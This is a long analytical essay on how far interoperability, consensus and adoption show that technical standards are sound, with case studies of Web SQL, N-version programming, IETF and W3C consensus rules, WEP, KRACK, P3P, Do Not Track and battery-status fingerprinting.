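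The document also shows a more serious problem than an unnoticed ambiguity, which is that the query language was never defined in the text. The two-sentence section on the language begins, "User agents must implement the SQL dialect supported by Sqlite 3.6.19". (A user agent is, in practice, a browser.) A team that wanted to build the feature without SQLite would have had to study that version of the program and copy its behaviour. The demand for independent implementations exposed this gap.

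Mozilla, which makes Firefox, refused to build Web SQL. Its June 2010 blog post, *Beyond HTML5*, argues that SQL has no single authoritative standard, that the best definition of SQLite's version was its manual, and that web pages should not depend on changes to one product. *Web SQL Database* (Lawson, 2014) collects earlier arguments from a W3C meeting and a mailing list. Robert O'Callahan of Mozilla wrote that SQLite does not enforce column types, so a page written for it might not work with most other engines. Almost every SQLite release also added features. He thought it was already agreed that "a pile of C code" was no basis for a web standard. Microsoft's representative did not expect to be able to ship an interoperable version either.

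Others thought the rule had killed a good feature. Maynard (2011) asked on the same mailing list whether the work had died because the most widely deployed database software in the world was "too good", and called this "a catastrophic failure of the W3C process". Apple had been shipping Web SQL for nearly two years by the 2009 dispute, and developers were using it in iPhone applications. Maciej Stachowiak of Apple asked whether several programs that use the standard C library would also fail to count as independent. A reader of Mozilla's post made a similar point about basic Internet connection software, which he said all modern operating systems had taken from one source.

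Stachowiak also accused Mozilla of looking for "lawyerly reasons" to stop a specification it disliked. The editor, Ian Hickson of Google, had offered to write out the SQL dialect in full, but saw little point if Mozilla would still refuse to build the feature. Mozilla already shipped SQLite inside Firefox, and O'Callahan admitted that using it for Web SQL would have been the easiest course. Lawson finds it a little disingenuous that Mozilla cited a lack of independent implementations when its own refusal to build one had contributed to that lack.

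The W3C was right not to call this text a finished standard, since nobody could have built the feature from it alone. The comparison with the C library is weak, because that library has a written specification and several independent versions. But the critics have a good point about the refusal. A second implementation may be missing because the text is inadequate, because the job is too expensive, or because a competitor doesn't want the feature. The rule blocks the standard in all three cases, which gives a large company that declines to implement the feature a good deal of power over the outcome.

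Mozilla preferred IndexedDB, a simpler store without a query language, and every major browser adopted it. Firefox's version also used SQLite, but Chrome's used a different engine, and the choice of engine is hidden from web pages. Shared code does much less harm when the specification describes the behaviour fully enough for others to replace the code.

Firefox never had Web SQL, but some other browsers kept it for years. WebKit (the engine behind Safari) removed it in 2019, and Chrome removed it in version 119. Chrome for Developers' *Deprecating and removing Web SQL* explains that SQLite's designers did not intend it to run hostile queries, which a browser has to expect. Google needed to keep updating SQLite to fix security faults, but the specification required the exact behaviour of version 3.6.19. This supports Mozilla's concern about tying the web to one product. The same page concedes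 that "People want SQL on the web for a reason" and suggests that developers bring their own database engines, which web pages can now load as ordinary code. The users who wanted the feature were right about the need, but they waited a long time for a replacement.

### How independent are separate teams?

A rule against shared code would have excluded the three browsers that implemented Web SQL, but it can't ensure that teams make different mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from N-version programming, a technique for making software more reliable. Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system takes the majority answer. The technique works best if the versions fail independently, because then two of them will rarely be wrong on the same input.

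John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in the 1980s. They had 27 graduate and senior undergraduate students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each write a program from the same specification without consulting one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 test inputs to enter the experiment, and Knight and Leveson used a different set for each so that the tests would not filter out faults the versions shared. They then ran all 27 versions on one million randomly generated inputs and counted a failure whenever any of the 241 yes-or-no outputs was wrong.

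Six versions never failed, and the average version failed on about seven inputs in ten thousand. But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times. That is about ten times the 127 expected if failures were independent, a figure recalculated in Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), rejected independence for this program at the 99% confidence level and concluded that engineers should use N-version programming with care.

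The students had not copied from each other. All the correlated failures involved versions from both universities, which are some 3,000 miles apart, and many of the faults looked unrelated in the code. A likely explanation is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Suppose that one input in a hundred is hard, and that each version fails on a hard input with probability 0.1 and never fails on an easy one. Each version then fails on one input in a thousand. If failures were independent, two given versions would fail together on one input in a million. Because the same inputs are hard for both, they fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one input in ten thousand, which is a hundred times as often, even though the programmers never influence each other.

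Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), had helped to invent N-version programming. He and three of his former students attacked the experiment. They argued that students working on a class project, without strict development standards, had not followed the real method. They considered 200 acceptance inputs far too few, the six-page specification too small to allow much diversity, and the rules for keeping programmers apart poorly documented. In their own study, six teams produced only one pair of identical faults among the 82 that testers removed before acceptance.

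Knight and Leveson answered each point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, written about five years after the first results. They said that the students had tested their own programs, and that the 200 inputs only checked that each version was suitable for the experiment. The isolation rules were the same as at UCLA, they wrote, but UCLA's longer, 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the teams less room to differ. They also stressed that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because versions with quite different faults can fail on the same input, and that the UCLA study had not published a test of independence. NASA later ran a larger experiment with 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to UCLA's. A group that included one of the critics analyzed the results and also rejected the hypothesis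 that versions fail independently.

The reply is convincing on the narrow question of whether a stricter method produces independent failures, since nobody had shown that it does and the one comparable test suggested otherwise. The criticism about scale and students is stronger, but it applies to all the university experiments, including UCLA's. Knight and Leveson themselves limited their conclusion to the program they had studied.

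Independence is also very hard to prove where it would matter most. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs. For critical systems on commercial aircraft, engineers usually take the requirement to be no more than one failure in a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years.

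*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Five coding agents running 23 models were given the original specification and asked for versions in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance inputs, and 27 of those made no errors on the million test inputs. Two or more versions failed on 429 of the inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if the versions failed independently.

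Most of these failures came from two of the specification's fifteen conditions, which ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them, especially when the points lie almost on a line. The agents had made the same mathematical mistake, which a clearer sentence might or might not have prevented. Two other conditions were ambiguous about which of two equivalent angles to compare with a threshold, and rounding made the two choices give different answers in very close cases.

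An interoperability test would have caught the second problem more easily than the first. If two programs get the same yes-or-no condition wrong, they give the same answer and pass the test. Ron and colleagues could see the error only because they had a separate reference program with the right answers. Among the 158 pairs of versions from different agents in which both had failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Different companies had built the agents, but testing these versions against each other would have missed their shared mistakes. Whether AI developers share weaknesses in this way matters for safety standards too.

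Separate versions are still useful. When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote within every possible group of three of the 48 versions, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group. Counting separate implementations therefore overstates the amount of independent evidence, but having a second one is still much better than having only one.

### What a pass supports and what it leaves untested

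When products from separate teams work together, this is good evidence for three things:

- **Clarity:** people who did not write the specification can build compatible products from it, at least for the parts that the tests exercised. The evidence is stronger if the teams had no common code and did not settle their differences in conversation.
- **Feasibility:** somebody with ordinary skills and tools can build what the specification describes.
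- **Some robustness:** the design works with products that differ in their internal workings, under the network conditions that the testers tried.

The same result leaves these matters untested:

- clauses and unusual inputs that no test reached, including messages that only an attacker would send;
- errors and readings that all the teams have in common;
- failures too rare to appear in the number of tests that anyone can run;
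- flaws in the design, which every correct implementation inherits;
- whether people need the feature, and whether using it causes or prevents harm.

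## What does consensus show, and when does it mislead?

Interoperability tests can't reveal a flaw that every correct product inherits from the specification, so standards bodies depend on people to read the text and object to such flaws. When a body declares consensus, it reports that it has dealt with the objections it received. How much this shows about the specification depends on what the body counts as dealing with an objection and on who was there to object.

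### Rough consensus and humming

In July 1992 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, summed up how the IETF worked: "We reject: kings, presidents and voting. We believe in: rough consensus and running code." According to APNIC, the registry that allocates Internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, ISO and the IEC had been developing a rival family of network standards called OSI. It had produced many documents but few products that worked together. In mid-1992 the Internet Architecture Board, a small group of senior engineers, announced that the Internet should adopt part of OSI. The reaction was so strong that the board reversed its decision and the IETF reorganised itself.

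*On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) gives the fullest account of what "rough consensus" came to mean. If the IETF required unanimity, one stubborn person could block everything. Under rough consensus, a working group's chair can overrule an objection if the group has truly considered it and concluded that it can answer the objection or that the problem isn't serious enough to stop the work.

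Suppose an engineer objects that a proposed protocol is clumsy and another design would be more elegant. Her colleagues agree that the other design is more elegant, but they already have working code close to the proposal and think an untested design is riskier. They have addressed her objection without changing the protocol to accommodate it. The chair can move on but must give her a reasoned explanation. She can appeal to the Area Director, then to the IESG and finally to the Internet Architecture Board. A technical error is always a valid ground for appeal.

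A chair should therefore judge consensus by which issues remain open, not by how many people are on each side. In one of Resnick's examples, a hundred participants call a protocol ready while a few warn that it has no way of slowing down and so will congest the network. If nobody answers that objection, there is no consensus. In another, a member of a small expert group loses an argument about an algorithm and recruits a hundred people, mostly from his own company, to write to the mailing list in his support. The chair asks whether they have any new information and gets no reply, and may then declare rough consensus with about five people in favour and a hundred against.

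The IETF would find it hard to vote anyway, because it has no members and so no list of voters. At meetings, chairs sometimes ask each side to hum. The hum roughly shows how much support an option has and how strongly people feel, but nobody can count it, which reminds participants that they aren't voting. Resnick treats humming as a way to choose which option's problems to discuss first. He warns that people may hum along with the crowd, and that the wording and order of the questions can change the result.

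He also rejects two kinds of agreement that look like consensus. In the first, a minority still believes that a proposal has a serious fault but gives up arguing. In the second, two objectors each drop their objection in exchange for the other's silence, which leaves both faults in the text.

Some participants disputed this account. *Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013) complained that the draft changed IETF practice instead of clarifying it. Under the 1998 rules for working groups, the dominant view prevails, 51% is not enough and "99% is better than rough", which suggests that percentages do matter. The July 2026 draft by Salz and colleagues drops the percentages but keeps the dominant view. It also lets a chair treat a meeting's decision as confirmed if a hundred people attended and only a few later object on the mailing list, provided that readers had time to consider the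 objections. A chair who concentrated on the numbers could easily overlook the engineers who warned about congestion. Resnick wrote that many IETF decisions had become indistinguishable from votes. Outsiders have to read the mailing list to learn which kind of consensus a document had.

### Formal objections and sustained opposition

The W3C's written definition of consensus is stricter. A substantial number of people must support a decision, and nobody may sustain an objection to it (Nottingham, 2024, *Consensus in Internet Standards*). If somebody does sustain an objection, the chair can still record a decision with dissent after the group has duly considered the dissenter's concerns.

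The dissenter can then file a Formal Objection. According to W3C's guide to the procedure, staff have 90 days to investigate and look for a solution that everybody accepts. If they fail, they write a report that presents both sides, and the decision goes to a Council drawn from the W3C's advisory board, its technical architecture group and its staff. The Council either overrules the objection or sustains it, which cancels the original decision, and it publishes its reasons. The objector has to make the case, and can't expect the Council to do the research for an objection that says only that a feature is bad for privacy.

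ISO's Guide 2 defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from "any important part of the concerned interests". Consensus also requires an attempt to take all views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments, but not unanimity. EU law repeats this definition.

These rules would handle the plug with the exposed live pins in different ways. Suppose one engineer on the committee points out that a child could touch the pins, and everybody else wants to finish. By Resnick's principles, the chair can't proceed until somebody has given the engineer a good answer. At the W3C, she could file a Formal Objection but would have to convince the Council. Under ISO's definition, opposition from a national consumer organisation could well count as coming from an important interest. Her own opposition might not, although the committee must still try to take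 it into account. A good argument from anybody has more protection under the IETF's wording than under ISO's, which gives more protection to organised interests.

### Why agreement might be evidence

Consensus is evidence that a specification is sound only if people would be less likely to agree on a flawed one. Suppose a draft has a 50% chance of having a serious flaw. If a working group would reach consensus on nine out of ten sound drafts but only three out of ten flawed ones, consensus raises the chance that the draft is sound from 50% to 75%. If the group would reach consensus on eight out of ten flawed drafts, because nobody would notice the flaw or everybody is tired, consensus raises the chance only to 53%.

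The case for trusting a standards body's consensus rests on four premises about the participants:

- Knowledge: they understand the subject well enough to spot flaws.
- Stake: they bear the cost of a bad choice, so they have a reason to look for flaws.
- Representation: they speak for everybody affected, so no kind of harm goes unmentioned.
- Independence: they judge for themselves, so that one person's mistake doesn't become everybody's.

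Where a premise is weak, defenders of open standards bodies can reply that anyone who spots a problem may join the mailing list and appeal if the chair ignores them.

The IETF's participants know a lot about networks. *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021) found that an RFC's most experienced author had usually taken part in the IETF for more than ten years. But someone can know how to build a protocol without knowing what it may do to people. Salz and colleagues warn that even on engineering questions, competent newcomers who don't know the Internet's architecture can reach "good working group consensus about a bad design". An Area Director can assign such a group a senior adviser, and chairs can recruit other experts, but these remedies work only if somebody realises what expertise is missing.

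The premise about stake holds for faults that break products. An engineer whose mail server can't talk to other servers will hear from her customers, but a fault that exposes those customers' messages may cost her company very little. Users' privacy therefore depends on people willing to argue for it. Nottingham recalls that during the work on QUIC, some network operators wanted the protocol to expose information to networks, while implementers and privacy advocates objected. After long discussions they settled on a single optional signal, the "spin bit", which neither side liked much. The open process let privacy advocates take part, but they still had to find the time to stay until the end.

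Representation is weaker. Among RFC authors whose location McQuistin and colleagues could establish, 44% were in North America in 2020, 40% in Europe and 14% in Asia, while Africa and South America had about 0.5% each. The ten most common employers accounted for 35% of authors, up from 26% in 2001. Authors are only some of the participants, but they have the most influence over the text. Nottingham (2024) writes in *Are Internet Standards Competitive or Collaborative?* that "outcomes are heavily influenced by who shows up". Three router makers who collaborate well will probably produce a specification that suits router makers, and people who arrive later have to argue against an established consensus.

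Resnick's principles provide a good reply here. If a single sound objection can outweigh a hundred supporters, a group affected by a specification needs only one person on the list. Even somebody who raises a problem and then disappears should get an answer. But the group's representative must know that the discussion is taking place and be able to express the worry in technical terms. The W3C's Council has to bear in mind that objectors often had too little voice in the original decision, but they still have to convince it. A patients' group that expects a harm that hasn't happened yet has much less evidence to offer than an engineer who can test whether a design is too slow.

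Independence matters most when many people agree. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if each person is right 60% of the time and judges independently, a majority of 11 people is right 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If those 101 people take their opinions from five colleagues, with about twenty followers each, the majority is right only 68% of the time. If they instead judge separately, but a shared habit of thought makes each of them right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

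Standards participants are far from independent of one another. Many have worked together for years, and Nottingham calls their collaboration clubby. The defence of discussion is that, although it makes people less independent, it brings out their reasons, which the chair is supposed to weigh. The evidence on whether discussion helps overall is mixed. The philosopher Boaz Miller reports in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* that some psychological studies found that critical discussion led groups towards the truth, while others found that it made them more extreme. Standards bodies could get some of the benefits of both independence and discussion by collecting written reviews before the discussion starts.

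### When consensus indicates knowledge

Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, asks when an outsider may infer from a consensus that the agreed view is true. He answers that shared knowledge must be the best explanation of the agreement, which means ruling out three others. The group may have been lucky, something may have systematically misled it, or its members may have agreed for reasons unrelated to the truth.

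Apparent consensus can hide disagreement. In a 1956 US National Academy of Sciences report on the biological effects of radiation, leading geneticists masked major disagreements about safe doses. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim expertise on the subject, and they believed that the public couldn't cope with scientific uncertainty.

For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, scientists wrongly agreed that too much acid caused stomach ulcers. Several largely separate influences favored this view. A prominent researcher had published an apparent refutation of the rival theory, which blamed bacteria. Accepted physiology suggested that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and drug companies had little interest in a one-time cure. In 1984 Barry Marshall challenged the consensus by infecting himself with the bacteria and curing himself with antibiotics.

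Miller proposes three conditions for trusting a consensus, which a group can meet to varying degrees. Its members must share standards of evidence, several kinds of evidence must appear to agree, and the members must be socially diverse. To show that social diversity matters in its own right, he imagines scientists agreeing that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, with support from both population studies and chemical analyses. He then supposes that tobacco companies funded all the studies. The evidence looks as varied as before, but the funding is now a better explanation of the agreement.

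The philosopher Jacob Stegenga disagrees, as Miller reports in his review. Stegenga accepts that diverse groups tend to consider more evidence, but he thinks that rigorous methods of assessment can achieve the same without them, and that too much diversity can make assessment less rigorous. The disagreement matters less for standards than it seems, because committees seldom have rigorous methods for predicting harm. When they have to rely on judgement instead, it makes sense to ask who is judging and who pays them.

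Miller's second condition concerns evidence, which the four premises leave out because they concern only people. A working group that has running code, operational experience and a security analysis has more evidence behind its agreement than one that has only discussed a text. Miriam Solomon, another philosopher whose work Miller reviews, criticizes the conferences at which American medical experts drew up consensus statements. She argues that a consensus statement is premature if the evidence is insufficient and redundant if the evidence is clear. Her critics reply that such meetings can answer practical questions that research alone doesn't settle, and can explain the reasoning.

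Standards committees face many practical questions where making progress matters more than which side wins. According to Nottingham, the group that wrote HTTP/2, a version of the web's main protocol, knew too little to settle a few issues, so it agreed to abide by a coin flip. This was sensible, but the agreement was no evidence that the winning option was better. In safety matters, one option may injure more people than the other, so a willingness to live with either is a poor guide. Chairs who ask Resnick's question, "Can anyone not live with choice A?", learn what participants will accept, but participants may accept a specification without believing that it is safe.

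### Voluntary adoption as a second check

When companies choose to use an approved specification, they provide evidence that the committee's agreement does not, because many of them were not in the working group and they are spending their own money. Nottingham argues that voluntary adoption also protects the committee. If approval forced everybody to adopt a specification, businesses and governments would have much stronger reasons to manipulate the process.

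This check is slow. Thaler and Aboba suggest waiting five to ten years before calling an average protocol a failure. A protocol fails if no mainstream product supports it, nobody installs or enables it, or nobody uses it once it is available. All three are true of any new protocol, so early adoption figures are weak evidence of failure.

Thaler and Aboba find that success comes most easily when the organisations that must pay for a change also benefit from it. Their example of the opposite is inter-domain multicast, which sends one stream of data to many receivers across several networks. It saved bandwidth, but every router between the sender and the receivers had to support it, and the applications got most of the benefit. Application developers instead sent a separate copy to each receiver, which was less efficient but needed nobody else's cooperation.

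The manufacturer pays for covered pins, but the child benefits. If buyers don't notice the difference, manufacturers may ignore a good specification that protects outsiders, for the same reason that network operators ignored multicast. Low adoption is therefore weak evidence against a safety specification, just as wide use is weak evidence that a design is safe.

McQuistin and colleagues studied more systematically what makes a specification succeed. They collected all 8,711 RFCs published through 2020, 2.4 million emails and records of 4,512 authors. To measure success, they used an earlier research team's labels for 251 RFCs, 155 of which also had detailed records of their authors and drafts. They trained statistical models to predict success from features of the documents, the authors and the email discussions.

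RFCs that built on existing work and had well-defined requirements and a clear area of application tended to do better. The best model reached an F1 score of 0.822, where 1 means it identified every success with no false alarms. How good this is depends on how common success was, because a rule that always predicted success would score 0.75 if 60% of the RFCs had succeeded and 0.82 if 70% had.

This may be consistent with Thaler and Aboba's finding that good technical design, in which they include a clear text, hardly affects early success. They mostly looked at well-known technologies, some of which were developed outside the IETF and became popular before anybody had improved the specification's text, while McQuistin and colleagues compared documents that had all been published as RFCs. A clear text may help one RFC succeed over another and still matter less than offering something people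 need. McQuistin and colleagues' results are also correlations, so they don't show that rewriting an unsuccessful RFC more clearly would have made it succeed. Both studies provide evidence about use, not about benefit or harm.

### When the law backs a standard

US purchasing policy, EU law and World Trade Organization recommendations all favour standards adopted by consensus. The law can also give a particular standard legal force. A harmonised standard, for example, is a European standard that the European Commission has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the corresponding EU law.

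Legal backing can help when manufacturers ignore a safety specification, because it gives them a reason to cover the pins even if buyers don't care. But if most companies adopt a standard because it makes it easier to comply with the law, their adoption no longer shows that they found it useful. Companies on the committee also gain from a lenient standard, which would give them the same legal protection at a lower cost. We therefore have to rely more on the committee's consensus, even though its members have more reason to distort it.

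Nottingham proposes keeping the legal requirement separate from the standard, so that the standard can still fail. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest messaging services to work with others, and an IETF group called MIMI is writing a protocol that could meet the requirement if it succeeds in the market. Similarly, the W3C had worked on accessibility for many years before regulators began to base requirements on its work. Keeping the two separate works well for messaging, where users can tell whether a message has arrived, but it helps less with harms that users can't easily notice.

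Consensus is most misleading when the people at risk take no part in the discussion. They may not know that a committee is discussing something that will affect them, and until they do, they can't use its open mailing list or right of appeal. A chair who conscientiously counts open issues will find none from them, whether or not the specification is safe. The committee has to ask them, or find records of what has happened to people in their position.

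## Have mature specifications failed to protect people?

Several mature specifications have failed to protect people, including some that had wide use, many independent products and years of discussion. The five cases below are well-known failures, so they show how specifications fail but not how often. Two Wi-Fi specifications had a design flaw, so products that followed the text had it too. Two web privacy specifications relied on websites to keep a promise that nobody checked. A battery feature for browsers exposed users to a harm that the standards process did not require anyone to look for.

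### A flaw in the design

The engineering association IEEE included Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP) in its first Wi-Fi standard in 1997. WEP was meant to stop casual eavesdropping, keep strangers off the network and prevent anyone from altering messages on the way. By 2001 manufacturers had built it into their hardware, many people were using it, and devices from different makers could decrypt each other's messages.

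WEP encrypts a message by combining it with a keystream, a long string of random-looking bits, using exclusive or (XOR), which gives 0 where two bits are equal and 1 where they differ. Both devices generate the keystream from a shared secret key and a 24-bit number, which the sender transmits unencrypted with each message. The number is meant to give every message a different keystream, because an eavesdropper can cancel out a keystream that two messages share. If the keystream is 1100 and the messages are 0110 and 1010, the encrypted versions are 1010 and 0110. Their XOR is 1100, which is also the XOR of the two original messages. Anyone who can guess the first message, 0110, can XOR it with this result to get the second without the key.

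In *Intercepting Mobile Communications* (2001), Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner calculated how soon an access point would reuse a number. There are about 16.8 million 24-bit numbers, and a busy access point that sends 1,500-byte packets at 5 megabits per second uses them all in about 11 hours. If it picks numbers at random, it will probably repeat one after about 5,000 packets, which takes a few minutes. The standard fixed the length at 24 bits, so "no compliant implementation can avoid" reuse. It also only recommended a new number for each packet, so a product that used the same number every time would still have conformed.

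Other engineers had already noticed the repeated keystreams in 2000. Borisov and colleagues also found that attackers could alter messages undetected, because WEP's checksum could catch accidental errors but not deliberate changes. They concluded that WEP met none of its three goals. They thought cryptographers would almost surely have caught many of the flaws before publication if asked, but the document cost hundreds of dollars and few had seen it. The designers apparently knew that repeated keystreams were dangerous, but the safeguard they included was too small.

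WEP's failure affected people who had never heard of it. Canada's privacy commissioner reported in 2007 that the retailer TJX was still using WEP when intruders stole the details of about 45 million payment cards. TJX believed the intruders first got in through the Wi-Fi at two of its shops.

IEEE replaced WEP in 2004 with the protocol known as WPA2, which had much better evidence of its security. In 2005 researchers published a proof that its handshake, the exchange in which a phone and a router agree on a key, produced a strong and secret key even if an attacker tampered with the messages. Other researchers had proved that its encryption was secure as long as no keystream repeated. In October 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of the Belgian university KU Leuven published KRACK, an attack that let someone within radio range decrypt WPA2 traffic without knowing the password.

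The attack works in five steps:

1. The router sends the third of the handshake's four messages. The phone starts using the new key and sets its packet counter, which does the job of WEP's 24-bit number, to zero.
2. The phone confirms with the fourth message, and the attacker blocks it.
3. The phone begins to send encrypted data.
4. The router, having received no confirmation, sends the third message again.
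5. The phone installs the same key again and resets its counter to zero, so its next packets reuse keystreams that it has already used.

Both proofs were apparently correct. According to the cryptographer Matthew Green's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), researchers had examined the handshake and the encryption separately, and apparently nobody had looked closely at the two together. One proof did not cover what a repeated message would do to the counter, while the other assumed that the counter never repeated. Green puts much of the blame on IEEE, which wrote the standard in private meetings and described the handshake only in scattered pieces of pseudocode. Researchers could get the text for free only six months after publication, when manufacturers were already building it into their products. *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, by Galois, a company that specialises in such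 proofs, adds that a specification may be too imprecise for a proof about it to guarantee security, and that real products may differ from the model in the proof.

Apple's iOS and Microsoft's Windows resisted this form of the attack because they refused the repeated third message, which the standard told them to accept. On Android 6, a repeated message made the phone install an all-zero key, which was far worse than the flaw in the standard.

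The researchers had kept the attack secret while manufacturers prepared updates. CERT/CC (2017), an American centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, lists manufacturers that it notified on 28 August, seven weeks before publication. The Wi-Fi Alliance, the industry group that certifies Wi-Fi products, told users that all their devices would go on working well together, "whether patched or unpatched". An interoperability test therefore could not have told a safe phone from a vulnerable one. The Alliance added a test for KRACK to its certification.

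IEEE adopted a countermeasure slightly different from the one Vanhoef and Piessens had proposed, and in 2018 the two researchers found ways around both. In 2020 Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger modelled the handshake, the encryption and several related mechanisms together in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*. They used Tamarin, a program that searches for any sequence of messages by which an attacker could break a protocol. Their model reproduced the KRACK attacks when it included no countermeasures, and they proved that the keys stayed secret once certain countermeasures were added. The proof came sixteen years after the standard. It covers the combination that the earlier work had left out, though it applies to the design and not to the code in any particular router.

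### A promise that nobody checked

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) was a W3C language in which websites could state their privacy policies as answers to multiple-choice questions. A browser could compare the answers with its user's preferences and, for example, refuse a cookie, a small piece of data that lets a site recognise a browser on later visits. The aim was to spare people from reading the policies themselves. Reading the policy of every site she visited, once each, would take a person an estimated 244 hours a year.

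P3P had most of the evidence of readiness that the W3C asks for, and its working group had an unusually broad membership. W3C (2000) expected the specification to advance after the group demonstrated two interoperable implementations. When P3P became a Recommendation in April 2002, W3C (2002) announced that privacy advocates, data protection commissioners and large companies had designed it together, and published praise from Microsoft, the advertising company DoubleClick and Britain's information commissioner. Internet Explorer and Netscape supported it. Cranor, Egelman and colleagues (2007), in *P3P Deployment on Websites*, found P3P policies on 10% of the sites in the top twenty results of typical searches, and on 21% for shopping searches.

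Many sites adopted P3P to get Internet Explorer to accept their cookies, not out of concern for privacy. By default, the browser blocked cookies from third parties, such as advertisers, unless they came with an acceptable "compact policy", a string of short codes that summarised what the site did with the data. An acceptable string worked whether or not it was true.

*Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) used a program to check compact policies from 33,139 websites for invalid codes, missing codes and codes that contradicted each other. It found errors at 11,176 sites, or 34%. Some were probably typing mistakes, but 2,756 sites had the same faulty string, which Microsoft's own support website had recommended as a way to stop Internet Explorer from blocking cookies. Amazon's policy consisted of the invented code "AMZN", and Facebook's had at one point been "HONK". Internet Explorer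 checked only for combinations of codes that it classed as bad, so it accepted invented codes, and about 98% of the faulty policies got their cookies through.

Policies with no formal errors could be just as misleading. A blog had recommended one such string, and 4,360 sites used it. The researchers examined 30 of these sites by hand. They found no written privacy policy on half of them, and none of the written policies on the others properly matched the string.

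The 34% figure is not an estimate for the whole web, because most of the addresses came from the records of a search engine built for P3P. Some companies also ran many sites with the same faulty string, and counting each domain only once lowers the share to 24%. However, a program cannot detect a false policy that is correctly formatted, so the proportion of untrue policies was probably higher than the proportion with errors.

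No one had the job of finding this out. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, had given its seal to 134 of the sites with errors, and told the researchers that its routine reviews did not cover P3P. Regulators from several countries had agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was legally binding, but by 2010 the US Federal Trade Commission had not acted against a false one. In 2011 customers sued Amazon over its compact policy. The judge dismissed the case, largely because the customers had not alleged any harm, but later let one claim in a revised complaint go ahead.

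Lorrie Cranor, who chaired the P3P working group and took part in the studies that exposed P3P's failure, argues in *Necessary But Not Sufficient* (2012) that the largest obstacle was a lack of incentives. Companies took an interest in P3P while the US government was threatening to regulate online privacy, and they lost interest when the pressure eased. The W3C closed the working group in 2006 because too few companies were taking part.

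The idea behind P3P may still have been good. Cranor describes an experiment in which 89 people used their own credit cards to buy two items through a search engine. Without privacy ratings, most bought from the cheapest site. With ratings in the search results, a significant number paid extra to buy from a site with a better policy. This suggests that accurate policies, clearly presented, could have changed what people did. However, the researchers had chosen the shops and arranged their prices, so the experiment did not reproduce conditions on the web.

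Do Not Track was technically much simpler. From 2011 a browser could add the line "DNT: 1" to each request to show that its user did not want advertisers to follow her from site to site. All the major browsers soon supported it. The line was so short that engineers could hardly misread it, but websites could ignore it.

A W3C working group of browser makers, advertisers and privacy advocates spent years failing to agree on what counted as tracking and what a site had to do when it received a Do Not Track signal. In 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal by default. Advertisers fairly objected that a default did not express a user's choice, but this also gave them a reason to ignore the signal. Roy Fielding, an editor of the specification, wrote a change that made the Apache web server disregard the signal from that browser. The main association of US online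 advertisers left the talks in 2013. Some companies, including Twitter and Pinterest, honoured the signal, but most did not.

The Do Not Track specification reached Candidate Recommendation in 2015, and the W3C closed the working group in January 2019 because too few sites and browsers were using the specification as written. Apple removed Do Not Track from Safari that year. It had found that trackers could use the setting to help recognise a browser, so turning it on might make a user slightly easier to track.

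Cranor had warned about this early on. MediaPost's *Professor* quotes her as saying that the industry considers self-regulatory privacy standards "entirely optional", and that no regulator had said otherwise. A successor called Global Privacy Control supports her view. It sends a very similar signal, and the main difference is that companies can be punished for ignoring it. California requires businesses to treat it as a valid request not to sell a person's data, and in 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle the state's claims, which included ignoring the signal.

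### A harm that nobody had to look for

The Battery Status API lets a web page read how much charge a device has left. (An API is a set of commands that one program offers to others.) It was meant to be helpful, for example by letting a word processor in a browser save more often when the battery was low. The specification became a W3C Candidate Recommendation in 2012 and stated that the feature had "minimal impact on privacy or fingerprinting" (recognising a device by its combination of characteristics). Firefox and the engine behind Safari added the feature that year, and Chrome added it in 2014. This met the W3C's requirement of two independent implementations, and by March 2016 the specification was one step from becoming a Recommendation.

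Lukasz Olejnik and three other researchers had published an analysis of the privacy risk in 2015. The API gave a page three figures: the charge level, the time until the battery would be empty and the time until it would be full. A tracking company with a script on both a news site and a shoe shop's site might see a laptop at 43% with 8,940 seconds left on the news site, and the same figures in the shop a few seconds later. The researchers estimated that millions of combinations were possible under normal conditions, so both visits probably came from the same laptop, especially if the Internet address also matches. The company can link the visits this way even if the user has just deleted her cookies or opened a private window.

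Firefox on Linux was worse because it reported the level more precisely, for example as 0.932874 instead of 0.93. Olejnik explains in *Battery Status readout as a privacy risk* that a script that took several such readings could work out the battery's actual capacity, using knowledge of how the operating system calculates them. The capacity changes slowly, so it could identify a computer for much longer than the charge level could.

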